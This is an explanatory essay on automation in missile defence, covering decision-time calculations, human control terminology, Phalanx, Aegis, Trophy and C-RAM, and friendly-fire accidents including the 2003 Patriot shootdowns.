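# Weapons that fire faster than people can decide: missile defence and the rules that replace human judgement on each shot

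## Control loops and the seconds available for a decision

Missile defence is the detection, tracking and destruction of missiles, rockets, shells and drones in flight. It uses weapons ranging from rapid-fire guns on warships to interceptor missiles that destroy warheads above the atmosphere. Some of these weapons have only seconds to work, and armed forces have long had versions that fire on their own once an operator has switched them on. Some engineers and officials therefore conclude that physical limits have already removed people from the decision to fire. How far they are right depends on which decision they mean and on how the available seconds are used.

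### The steps of an engagement

A defensive engagement follows much the same steps whatever the weapon. A sensor, usually a radar, detects an object. The system joins repeated detections into a track, which is an estimate of the object's position and course. Then a person or a computer has to identify the object as an enemy missile, a friendly aircraft, an airliner, or a false echo from waves or coastline. If it is a threat, the system assigns a weapon to it, fires, and either guides the interceptor to a meeting point or corrects the gun's aim. The last step is to assess whether the threat is gone or needs another shot.

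*An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) describes how the Ship Self-Defense System, which links a US Navy ship's radars to its short-range weapons, engages threats. In Whitely's account, the crew enter the conditions for semi-automatic and automatic firing before there is anything to shoot at. The sensors then search, and the computers build tracks, rank the threats and match weapons to them. The operators watch while the system manages each engagement through to intercept.

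The inner loop is the fast cycle in which the weapon system detects, tracks, assigns, fires at and follows one target. The outer loop is the much slower cycle in which people decide whether the system is on, where, against what and under which rules. A per-shot decision is a person's judgement about one engagement, made before the weapon fires, and it puts a human inside the inner loop.

The outer loop can be quite specific. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) prints a sample of the firing orders that officers assign to a sector around the ship. The sample's conditions for an automatic missile launch include a radar track in the air, a speed of at least 500 knots and an identity of "unknown". The order authorises two missiles and keeps decoys semi-automatic. Whoever approves such an order judges a class of future targets before seeing any of them.

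### In, on or out of the loop

The usual terms for the human's role use the same image. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, takes its definitions from the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets but fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and fires while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and fires without human input. In practice, people also use "out of the loop" for weapons that an operator could stop in principle but hardly in time. *Warfare* (2026) uses it that way for Phalanx, the US Navy's automatic close-in gun, and for Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets.

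The terms are widely used. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites their use by technology companies, legal scholars and the White House, which has put the phrase into its nuclear policy. They are less useful for classifying actual weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes the Phalanx gun as normally under direct human control, with an automatic mode for attacks too large for a person to follow, so the same gun can fall into either of two categories depending on its mode.

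Whether a weapon has a human in its control loop depends on how much of the attack the loop includes. A 2024 essay in Providence gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot finds a track on the aircraft's radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a chosen volume of space, turns on its own radar, picks up the track and works out the best path to hit it. The pilot is in the loop if it covers the whole attack, including the decision to release, but not if it covers only the steering. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces munitions that complete an attack unaided after launch back to a radar-guided glide bomb of 1945.

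Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons, proposes dropping the terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop and speaking of human judgement instead. His main reason is that the loop terms imply continuous human supervision of each weapon, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have. He also thinks that officials confuse two loops, the tactical one around a single weapon and the operational one in which a commander authorises force, and therefore cite a requirement that does not exist. The essay in Providence adds that defining a person's role by its position relative to a machine's control loop puts the machine's task first, when planners should start from the human's task and ask where the machine can help.

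A third criticism concerns the engineering origin of the phrase "in the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) traces it to early diagrams of remotely operated robots, in which a circuit ran from sensor to actuator and back, and a human could join it. Software that only produces decisions has no such return path, so there is no loop for a human to be in. This objection is weaker in missile defence, where the circuit is real. The Phalanx radar, for instance, feeds a closed loop that corrects the gun's aim. For these weapons, the problem is mostly that there are two loops and speakers don't say which one they mean, though they easily could.

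Almost any weapon that a responsible person has authorised and launched satisfies "human judgement", so the phrase distinguishes fewer cases than the terms it would replace. Horowitz openly wants the US military to adopt autonomy faster, and a requirement that existing weapons already meet suits that aim. The essay on The Cove suggests a narrower term, "human-starts-the-loop", in which people set the firing conditions and activate the weapon, and then it runs. The essay reserves this arrangement for engagements in which people cannot keep up, and calls a human in the loop the only acceptable arrangement where operators have minutes or hours, as they did in drone strikes when the essay was written.

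### The argument from physics

The claim that people cannot keep up deserves to be set out in steps, because some of them are firmer than others.

1. A defence can stop a missile only between the moment its sensors detect it and the last moment at which an interceptor can still reach it.
2. The curve of the Earth and the speeds of the two missiles fix the length of that interval.
3. Tracking and the interceptor's flight use up part of it, and the rest is shorter than a person needs to judge one engagement.
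4. The defenders will not accept a hit.

Therefore the weapon must fire without a per-shot decision.

Prengaman and colleagues, engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, calculated how long a ship has to respond to a sea-skimming missile, which flies just above the waves. The ship may not see the missile until it is about 10 nautical miles away. At half a nautical mile per second, the missile would arrive in 20 seconds. A manual decision typically takes 15 seconds, they estimated, which would leave 5 for everything else. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a similar argument about time in a podcast that SecurityWeek reported on in March 2026, using a hypothetical case with 90 seconds to answer a Chinese hypersonic missile. He added that an automatic response would carry little risk, since it would happen in space against an object already on the attack. That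 claim is about the consequences of a mistake, which the missile's speed does not determine.

A simple formula gives the time left for judgement:

decision time = (detection range − intercept range) ÷ threat speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time

If several missiles arrive together and each needs its own judgement, the time for each decision is the result divided by the number of missiles. In *Missile Defense Problem*, Boord and Hoffman calculate distance from reaction time instead. A missile travelling at the speed of sound comes 3.43 kilometres closer during the 10 seconds a system takes to react.

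This example uses round numbers that describe no particular ship. The horizon limits a radar's detection range to roughly 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres up can therefore detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 27.6 kilometres away. (The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives 2 to 5 metres as the usual height of sea-skimmers, so this missile is at the height where they are easiest to detect.) Suppose the crew wants to hit the missile at 5 kilometres, the ship needs 5 seconds to establish a track, and its interceptor averages 900 metres per second and so flies for 5.6 seconds. The missile travels 22.6 kilometres between detection and interception. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, that takes 75 seconds and leaves about 65 for a decision.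 At 900 metres per second, it takes 25 seconds and leaves about 14.5.

The last two rows below change one assumption each.

| Illustrative case | One missile | Each of eight arriving together |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, radar at 20 m, intercept at 5 km | 65 s | 8 s |
| 900 m/s, radar at 20 m, intercept at 5 km | 14.5 s | 1.8 s |
| 900 m/s, radar at 20 m, first intercept at 10 km | 3.5 s | 0.4 s |
| 900 m/s, radar at 1,000 m, intercept at 5 km | 139 s | 17 s |

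At the engineers' figure of 15 seconds per decision, one operator could judge four of the slower missiles in turn but not a fifth. A single fast missile leaves slightly too little time for one decision, and eight leave far too little. Prengaman and colleagues give 15 seconds as a typical value without experimental evidence, but even a person three times as quick could not judge all eight fast missiles in time, so the argument from physics is sound on this point.

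A person could still press the button for each shot, but with 1.8 seconds per missile, they would only have time to react by reflex. The US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons has said that an operator who only reflexively approves the system's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

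Dividing the 14.5 seconds by eight assumes that each missile needs its own decision. A commander who sees eight tracks come from one hostile launcher might reasonably judge the raid as a whole, and would then have the full 14.5 seconds. Whether a single judgement is good enough depends on how sure anyone can be that all eight tracks are missiles.

### What the formula leaves to people

The second premise is weaker than it seems, because detection range depends on the height of the radar, which navies choose. A radar on an aircraft or balloon at 1,000 metres would bring the fast missile into view at about 140 kilometres, increasing the time available from 14.5 seconds to more than two minutes. The National Research Council made the same recommendation in general terms, but warned that height does not help against a missile that reflects too little radar energy to be detected. An elevated radar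 also costs money and has to be in the air at the right moment, but a navy that goes without one is choosing to give its officers less time.

Prengaman and colleagues start from the chance of defeating every missile in a raid. If one shot works with probability P, then M shots at the same missile work with probability 1 − (1 − P)^M, and the chance of stopping all N missiles is that figure raised to the power N. If each shot succeeds 80 per cent of the time and eight missiles attack, the ship escapes untouched about 17 per cent of the time with one shot at each missile and about 94 per cent with three. Designers therefore want several shots, typically three. But a second shot needs room behind the first, so the first intercept has to happen farther out. In the table, moving it from 5 to 10 kilometres cuts the decision time from 14.5 seconds to 3.5. On a ship that depends on its own low radar,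 every extra layer takes away some of the time for a human decision. Layers supplied by other ships and aircraft have the opposite effect, because they thin out the raid before it arrives.

In the illustrative case, the decision time reaches zero at a missile speed of about 2,100 metres per second, and above that speed even a computer cannot fire in time. The National Research Council described this as a progression from shoot-look-shoot (fire, check, fire again) to two quick shots, then one, then none, at which point the ship depends on jamming and decoys. Removing the human does not help against missiles that fast, and the decision that matters is whether to send the ship within their range.

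Crews sometimes had time to decide but lost it. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. According to the timeline on the history blog Station HYPO, the first missile flew for about two minutes. A lookout saw the launch but took it for a distant surface contact. A minute before impact, the officer in charge allowed the crew to put the Phalanx gun on standby, and a later report of an incoming missile never reached him. Whitely concludes that ships need an instant response even in peacetime. The timeline supports at least as well the reading that two minutes would have been enough for a judgement, but the crew lacked an accurate picture of the situation and did not have the gun in the right setting.

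Peacetime settings usually reflect the rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where and against whom a force may fire. Firlej and Taeihagh note that governments often classify these rules. The rules belong to the outer loop, but they affect how much time is available in the inner one. If a crew may not fire until a track has shown hostile intent, their firing time starts only then, and a longer-range radar does not add to it. Whitely retells a scenario from a Navy planning document in which commanders, anxious not to start a war, keep the rules so strict that they are "effectively collapsing the battlespace". The rules protect airliners and neutral aircraft but leave the ships less time to defend themselves.

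Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that limits of this kind can give people real control, even when no one supervises the moment of firing, if people fix the conditions of use, restrict where a system operates and tie each deployment to a definite human decision. Control then depends more on how well people set the limits and how often the machine makes mistakes within them. Prengaman and colleagues say automation brings a risk of false engagements with little or no time to intervene, and they describe how the Navy's engineers limited this risk. The engineers specified that a false automatic missile launch should be a hundred times rarer than a false recommendation to an operator, who can still refuse it. For the close-in gun, false automatic firing should be ten times rarer. The Navy classifies the base rate from which both figures follow.

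## Ships and vehicles that defend themselves: Phalanx, Aegis and Trophy

Phalanx has so few settings that it is easy to tell which decisions its crew makes beforehand and which it leaves to the machine. It is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun with its own search radar, tracking radar and computer on one mount. The US Navy first sent it to sea in 1980 as a last defence against missiles that had got past a ship's other weapons. By February 2007, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, 22 navies had it and about 900 had been built.

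### How Phalanx picks a target

The search radar measures the distance, bearing, speed, heading and height of whatever it detects. The computer then tests whether each contact is coming closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship if it isn't heading straight for it, and whether its speed falls between a minimum and a maximum. The operator can adjust both speed limits. The gun doesn't use identification friend or foe (IFF), the coded radio replies by which friendly aircraft identify themselves. Because the tests use only movement, a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship can pass them just as a missile would.

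According to NavWeaps, the 1988 version of Phalanx, when under automatic control, ranks the first six threats at about 10,000 yards (9.1 kilometres) and engages at about 4,000 yards (3.6 kilometres). Other descriptions give an opening range closer to two kilometres. Between ranking and firing, the mount swings towards the target and the tracking radar takes over from the search radar. Once the gun fires, the radar follows both the target and the bullets, and the computer adjusts the aim until the two meet. The system then assesses whether the target has been destroyed and either stops or keeps firing. Later versions fire 75 rounds a second, which would empty a full magazine in about 20 seconds.

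*Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a chapter in the U.S. Navy training manual *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), describes two main modes for the Phalanx gun. In automatic mode, the computer carries out the whole sequence, including firing. In manual mode, it does everything up to firing, then displays "recommend fire" and waits for the operator to shoot. The crew can run the gun from a panel nearby or from one in the combat information centre, where officers direct the ship in combat. An override lets the operator break off an engagement.

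In manual mode, the operator therefore has only a short time to question a conclusion the system has already reached. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes about 18 seconds to get from the ranking distance to the 4,000-yard firing distance. At 900 metres per second it takes six. Prengaman and colleagues allowed 15 seconds for a manual decision, which is just short enough for the slower missile but too long for the faster one. An operator supervising the automatic mode has the same few seconds to notice that something is wrong and use the override.

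The crew makes its useful decisions earlier, when it chooses whether to switch the gun on, in which mode, with what speed limits and with which friendly forces nearby. The current version, Block 1B, adds an infrared camera. RTX, the manufacturer, says in *Last line of defense* that it also adds control stations where operators can identify a target by eye before engaging it. Identifying targets by eye matters more than it used to because Block 1B, according to the U.S. Navy's fact file, can also counter small fast boats, helicopters and drones. A propeller-driven attack drone may fly no faster than a light aircraft, so if a crew lowers the minimum speed to catch the drone, the speed test no longer protects the light aircraft.

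### Aegis and its written firing conditions

Aegis is the combat system that links radar, computers and missiles on American cruisers and destroyers. Its missiles reach far beyond gun range, into airspace the ship shares with airliners and friendly fighters, so testing only how a target moves would be too crude. The ship's officers instead write doctrine statements, which combine conditions such as speed, altitude, bearing and identification, and set what the system does with a track that meets all of them.

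Suppose that a captain expects sea-skimming missiles from a hostile coast to the east. An invented statement might cover any track that approaches from the eastern sector, below 100 metres, faster than 250 metres per second and without a friendly IFF reply. An airliner also cruises at around 250 metres per second, so the speed condition alone would not exclude it, but the altitude condition would, because it cruises at about 10,000 metres. A friendly fighter can fly as low and as fast as the missile. If it does, only its bearing or its IFF reply can exclude it, so a fighter returning from the east with a broken transponder would meet every condition.

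A statement like this is a pre-authorised rule. A responsible person approves a firing condition beforehand, and the machine acts when a track meets that condition. Aegis has worked this way since the 1980s and is the longest-serving large example. It also uses delegated tiers, which are levels of automation that each have a named authority and limits on what they permit.

Published accounts usually list four modes for Aegis. In manual mode, operators direct each step of the engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the shot and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM (for Standard Missile, the ship's main interceptor) automates more of the preparation but still needs a human action before launch. In Auto-Special, the system launches by itself at tracks that meet the criteria in the active doctrine statement, while the crew watches.

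The ship's captain has authority over all four modes, approves the statements and is responsible for every weapon the ship releases. The captain can delegate release to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight when the captain is elsewhere. Finer divisions of authority, such as who may activate a particular statement in Auto-Special, belong in each ship's battle orders, which the Navy does not publish. The crew can stop the system by deactivating the statement, dropping to a lower mode or ordering the system to break off the engagement. A keyed switch can also block all launches.

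The value of these controls depends on when the crew uses them. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) stresses that Aegis can revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. According to the essay on The Cove, however, Aegis crews monitor the automatic mode and will step in if it malfunctions, but they know they may be too slow, so they work hard on the settings before activating it. Both accounts can be right, because a crew that expects friendly aircraft in ten minutes has ample time to change mode but may have no time to save an aircraft that the system is already engaging.

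According to the essay, a ship in the crowded Persian Gulf will set different conditions from one far out in the Pacific, and crews have to revise them as they gain experience. The essay offers the Aegis process as a first template for other autonomous weapons, but it doesn't settle when an operator should be allowed to switch such a weapon to full autonomy or when the operator should switch it back. Those are the hardest questions for any system of tiers, because a careful rule does little good if an officer activates it in the wrong place.

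The best-known Aegis errors also followed human orders to fire, not automatic firing. USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, and USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in 2024.

### Protection for vehicles and bases

Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael, protects tanks against rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles. Small radar panels around the vehicle detect an incoming projectile, and a computer works out whether it will hit. If it will, a launcher on the side of the tank fires a burst of metal fragments into the projectile's path. Iron Fist, another Israeli system, launches a small interceptor that explodes near the projectile.

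ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay from an American policy group, gives the reaction time of both systems as milliseconds. They need to be that fast because street fights happen at short range. A grenade travelling at roughly 300 metres per second from 100 metres away arrives in a third of a second. A person needs most of that time just to react to a flash, so the decision-time formula gives zero or less, leaving no time for judgement. The case for leaving the human out of the inner loop is stronger here than on any ship, since no elevated radar could give a tank crew enough extra time in a narrow street. The commander instead decides whether to have the system on.

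That decision affects the soldiers outside as much as the crew inside. Infantry often walk close to tanks in towns, partly to find the people with the grenades. When the system fires, blast and fragments fly out from the side of the vehicle, and the grenade may explode in the air nearby. Nobody can check at that moment who is standing there. Their safety has to depend on earlier choices, such as how far from the tank the infantry walk, which launchers are active and whether the crew switches the system off when civilians crowd around.

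Counter-rocket guns protect a larger area and have slightly more time. The American version, C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), is a Phalanx on land, connected to radars that detect rockets and shells soon after launch. According to NavWeaps, when the radars find an incoming round, the system sets off strobe lights so that people on the base can take cover, and clears the gun to fire. One type of ammunition takes 3.69 seconds to reach its effective range of about 2,000 metres against mortar shells. The gun therefore has to fire well before the shell is overhead, which leaves less time for judgement.

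The land gun also differs from the naval one in what happens to rounds that miss. The naval gun fires solid tungsten rounds, which keep going until they hit something or fall into the sea. C-RAM fires explosive rounds that self-destruct in the air, a change that NavWeaps attributes to the risk to civilians and friendly troops. Because this safeguard is built into the ammunition, it does not depend on anyone's judgement in the few seconds available.

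### Successes and accidents

On 30 January 2024, a cruise missile that Houthi forces had fired from Yemen came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea. The ship's Phalanx gun shot it down (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). It was the gun's first success against a Houthi missile. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers a nautical mile in about six seconds. An operator who promptly pressed the button on a "recommend fire" signal could still have had the same result, so the interception does not prove that automatic mode was necessary.

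The gun's best-known error in combat came on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. An Iraqi battery fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles, and the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that creates a false radar echo. The frigate USS Jarrett, two to three nautical miles away, had its Phalanx in automatic target-acquisition mode. The gun locked onto the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit Missouri without injuring anyone. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester dealt with the attack using its own missiles.

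The gun first mistook a decoy for a target. Its speed test should have rejected the chaff, which drifts with the wind. The error was dangerous because Jarrett's crew had set the gun to fire automatically, even toward the friendly battleship Missouri, and none of its three tests took account of where Missouri was. A decoy that helps one ship can mislead the gun on another, which suggests one good reason to keep decoys semi-automatic, as Prengaman and colleagues' sample firing order does.

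Most of the other known accidents happened in exercises or in port.

| Year and ship | What happened | Where the error lay |
|---|---|---|
| 1983, USS Antrim | The gun hit a target drone at close range. Debris bounced off the sea, set fire to the ship and killed a civilian instructor. | Exercise plan: the gun worked, but the drone came too close |
| 1989, USS El Paso | The gun hit a drone, then fired again as it fell. Rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killed an officer and injured a petty officer. | Machine and exercise plan: the computer still treated the wreck as a threat, and another ship was in the line of fire |
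| 1994, USS Lake Erie | The gun fired two rounds from its berth in Pearl Harbor during a maintenance test. | People: the crew had not inspected the gun properly |
| 1996, JDS Yūgiri | The Japanese destroyer's gun shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a target. Both crew members ejected safely. | Person: the gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early |

Investigators reached the findings on Lake Erie and Yūgiri, while the other two are judgements based on the circumstances. The Yūgiri case suggests that a human order is not enough protection. An officer gave one, but the gun then followed the aircraft instead of the target behind it.

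Failing to fire is also an error, and it can kill more people. USS Stark lost 37 of its crew with its Phalanx on standby. Maintenance is another weak point. Navy readiness data from 1997 to 1999, cited by NavWeaps, put the gun's availability between 72 and 81 per cent, so a captain relying on it as the last layer of defence might have found it out of order about one time in four or five.

Ships had to defend themselves much more often during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. On 7 May, Iranian forces launched missiles, drones and small boats at three American destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the region, reported that none was hit, but did not name the weapons that had protected them. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Confirms Iranian Attack on U.S. Navy Destroyers in Strait of Hormuz*, reports that Iranian officials had earlier claimed hits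 on American warships near the strait, which the command denied. Pulse's *US Navy destroys Iranian missile facilities following attack on ships* lists Phalanx guns among the weapons used, but one news report is thin evidence. *Ocean Warrior Defenses*, a trade commentary by Osborn, suggests that threats in the region have seldom got through to the shortest-range guns.

USS Spruance destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its deployment, Bahtic (2026) reported in November in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*. USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. fended off scores of missiles and drones, according to Hlad (2026) in *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*. These totals do not separate automatic engagements from those that a person approved, so nobody outside the Navy can calculate how often the automatic modes go wrong.

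On land, C-RAM fired at drones and rockets over the US embassy in Baghdad in mid-March 2026. A security official quoted in Asianet Newsable's *C-RAM Defence System Guns Down Drones, Rockets* counted three drones and four rockets in the attack. A witness cited by Reuters in Avaz's *Američku ambasadu od udara spasilo moćno oružje* said the gun shot down two drones and a third struck inside the compound.

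### Limits that make automatic firing tolerable

Many people who want tight limits on autonomous weapons exempt these defences, and US policy has long treated them as a special case. The usual reasons are that the target is a projectile, the defended zone is small, and the people responsible are close by.

ARI wants a minimum review time before attacks on people and vehicles, but would exclude Trophy, Iron Fist and C-RAM, because physics sets the time available and the target is a projectile already in flight. The kind of target matters most. If C-RAM wrongly predicts that a mortar shell will land on the base, it wastes ammunition, but there is no one aboard the shell to kill. The shell is also hard to confuse with anything else, because it follows an arc that no aircraft flies.

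The same reasoning covers only part of what Phalanx and Aegis do. Neither is limited to projectiles, and the Navy has expanded Phalanx's targets to include boats and helicopters with people in them. Restricting a weapon to one class of target is a good safeguard when the machine can measure something unique to that class, but a weaker one when it measures speed and direction, because a friendly aircraft can match a missile in both.

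A small zone helps because fewer friendly forces and bystanders enter it. CNAS reports that the US military has restricted what types of target its autonomous weapons can attack, and how widely and how long they can search. Its example is LOCAAS, an air-launched weapon designed to search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) for missile launchers. LOCAAS passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong targets as the search area or time increased.

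Phalanx covers a much smaller area. NavWeaps gives its maximum effective range as 1,490 metres, which makes a circle of about 7 square kilometres around the ship. But its bullets can travel 5,500 metres, so the gun can hurt people within a circle of 95 square kilometres, nearly 14 times as large. Missouri was well outside the smaller circle when Jarrett's rounds hit it. A geographical limit for such a weapon should therefore take in the whole area where missed shots can land.

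Having the crew close by is a more ambiguous safeguard. Sailors and tank crews know their surroundings better than a distant operator would, they can switch the weapon off, and it is clear who is in charge. They will also die if the weapon fails to fire, so they have a strong reason to keep its settings sound and just as strong a reason to leave it in automatic mode when friends or civilians are near.

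Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, reject the idea that such limits amount to real control. They catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems and examined four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision and ended up with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". In their view, meaningful control requires an operator who understands how the system chooses targets, where it is weak and what the situation is, and who can question the machine's choice in the specific case.

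Phalanx in automatic mode would struggle to meet the last condition against a fast missile, and Trophy could not meet it. Supporters of such weapons would answer that people do this questioning earlier, when they choose the settings. Bode and Watts count those earlier steps as part of control but consider the human's role at the point of use decisive. The failures they examined all involved guided missiles fired at aircraft, so they are stronger evidence against automatic modes on systems like Aegis than against Trophy, which stops grenades fired at tanks.

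They also argue, apart from the risk of accidents, that each automatic defence states accept makes a smaller human role seem normal for the next one. The history of Phalanx gives this some support. The Navy bought it to stop missiles and fast, low-flying aircraft, and it now also engages boats, helicopters and drones. The designers did add a camera so that an operator could look at a target before the gun fires, but there may not be time to look if the target is coming fast.

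## Patriot in 2003: friendly aircraft shot down under human supervision

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Its crews often have longer to decide than a ship's crew facing a sea-skimming missile, and two soldiers sit at the screens of each battery. Even so, during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto the aircraft.

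### What the crew sees and decides

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station on a truck, where an officer and an assistant sit side by side. When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it as an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The software bases this on the object's flight path and a few other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF request. The crew sees the result as a symbol. They can call up the data behind it, such as the object's speed, but that takes another step and some time.

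Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The difference matters most when the operator hesitates, because a ten-second delay holds back the shot in semi-automatic mode but allows it in automatic mode. In either mode, an operator can abort a missile in flight.

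Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

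In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came in too fast for crews to handle each step, so they switched to automatic mode. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army came out of the war trusting automatic mode. According to Hawley, the Army then cut crews' training and assigned less experienced soldiers to them. He also found that automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun.

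### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, reports that a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) request and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet (about 5,500 metres) and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

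A minute is four times the 15 seconds that Prengaman and colleagues allowed for a manual decision. The summary does not name the operating mode, but it describes the crew launching the missile, which is consistent with semi-automatic mode. The crew had time to make a judgement and made one, with almost no information in front of them to contradict the symbol.

The inquiry found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in existence worldwide and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The inquiry also found that the rules of engagement let the crew act on the classification without any further test strong enough to identify a friendly aircraft.

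The rule in effect treated the lack of an IFF reply as evidence that an aircraft was hostile, and the IFF check failed on both sides. The Tornado's encrypted signal had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the second code would not have saved the Tornado if the power failure disabled its whole transponder.

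The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. A second essay on The Cove points out that the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF. A crew with the full air picture would have seen a friendly aircraft flying with the supposed missile, and would have been more likely to override the computer.

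Training made an override even less likely. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, describes the operators who shot down the Tornado as newly trained. The board considered them fully trained, but found that their training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones and did not teach them to recognise false alarms. It also concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Supporters of a minimum delay before firing now cite this finding.

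The American investigation was less critical of the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed procedures and rules and had not been negligent. The British inquiry agreed that the crew obeyed the rules, but counted those rules among the causes.

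### The F-16

A day later, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. Central Command told the Associated Press at the time that the pilot fired a radar-homing missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no one. This time the pilot mistook an American battery for an Iraqi one.

What the Patriot crew saw is less certain. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing. StrategyPage (2003), a military news site that cites no source, reported that the crew was sheltering from mortar fire with the radar and launcher on automatic, and that the software apparently recognised the F-16 from its IFF signal. If that is right, nobody was supervising the battery. Neither account gives a timeline in seconds.

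Pilots had reason to be nervous of Patriot by then. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes a history of the air war that describes how allied crews reacted when a Patriot radar locked onto them. They dropped chaff, turned hard and called the airborne radar controllers to get the lock broken. Repeated false alarms from an automatic ground system can make aircrew more likely to make mistakes.

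### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders left the batteries' computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley understood this as an attempt to get a second look before each shot.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from a mission near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account of the first three steps below, and Hawley explains the last two.

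1. One Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for a missile and told the battalion's command post, which also marked the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the aircraft and concluded that a missile was heading for it.
3. Each report made the others look right, and all three crews grew more confident.
4. The officer directing the battle at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
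5. Because the battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, it fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

The interceptors killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the battery would then fire by itself. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire, although a chain of people was supervising.

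*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that the battalion's data recorders were not working, so nobody can say exactly how many seconds each step took. Riggs, who had been with the battalion before and during the invasion, investigated for a Texas television station. His account of the shootdown relies on unnamed Army sources, who said the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position. They said pressing one button would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before the crew could check.

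Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. There was no ballistic missile where the computer predicted one, so when the interceptor switched on its seeker near that point, it found the F/A-18. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, adds that Patriot radars close together could create such ghost tracks when they followed the same aircraft.

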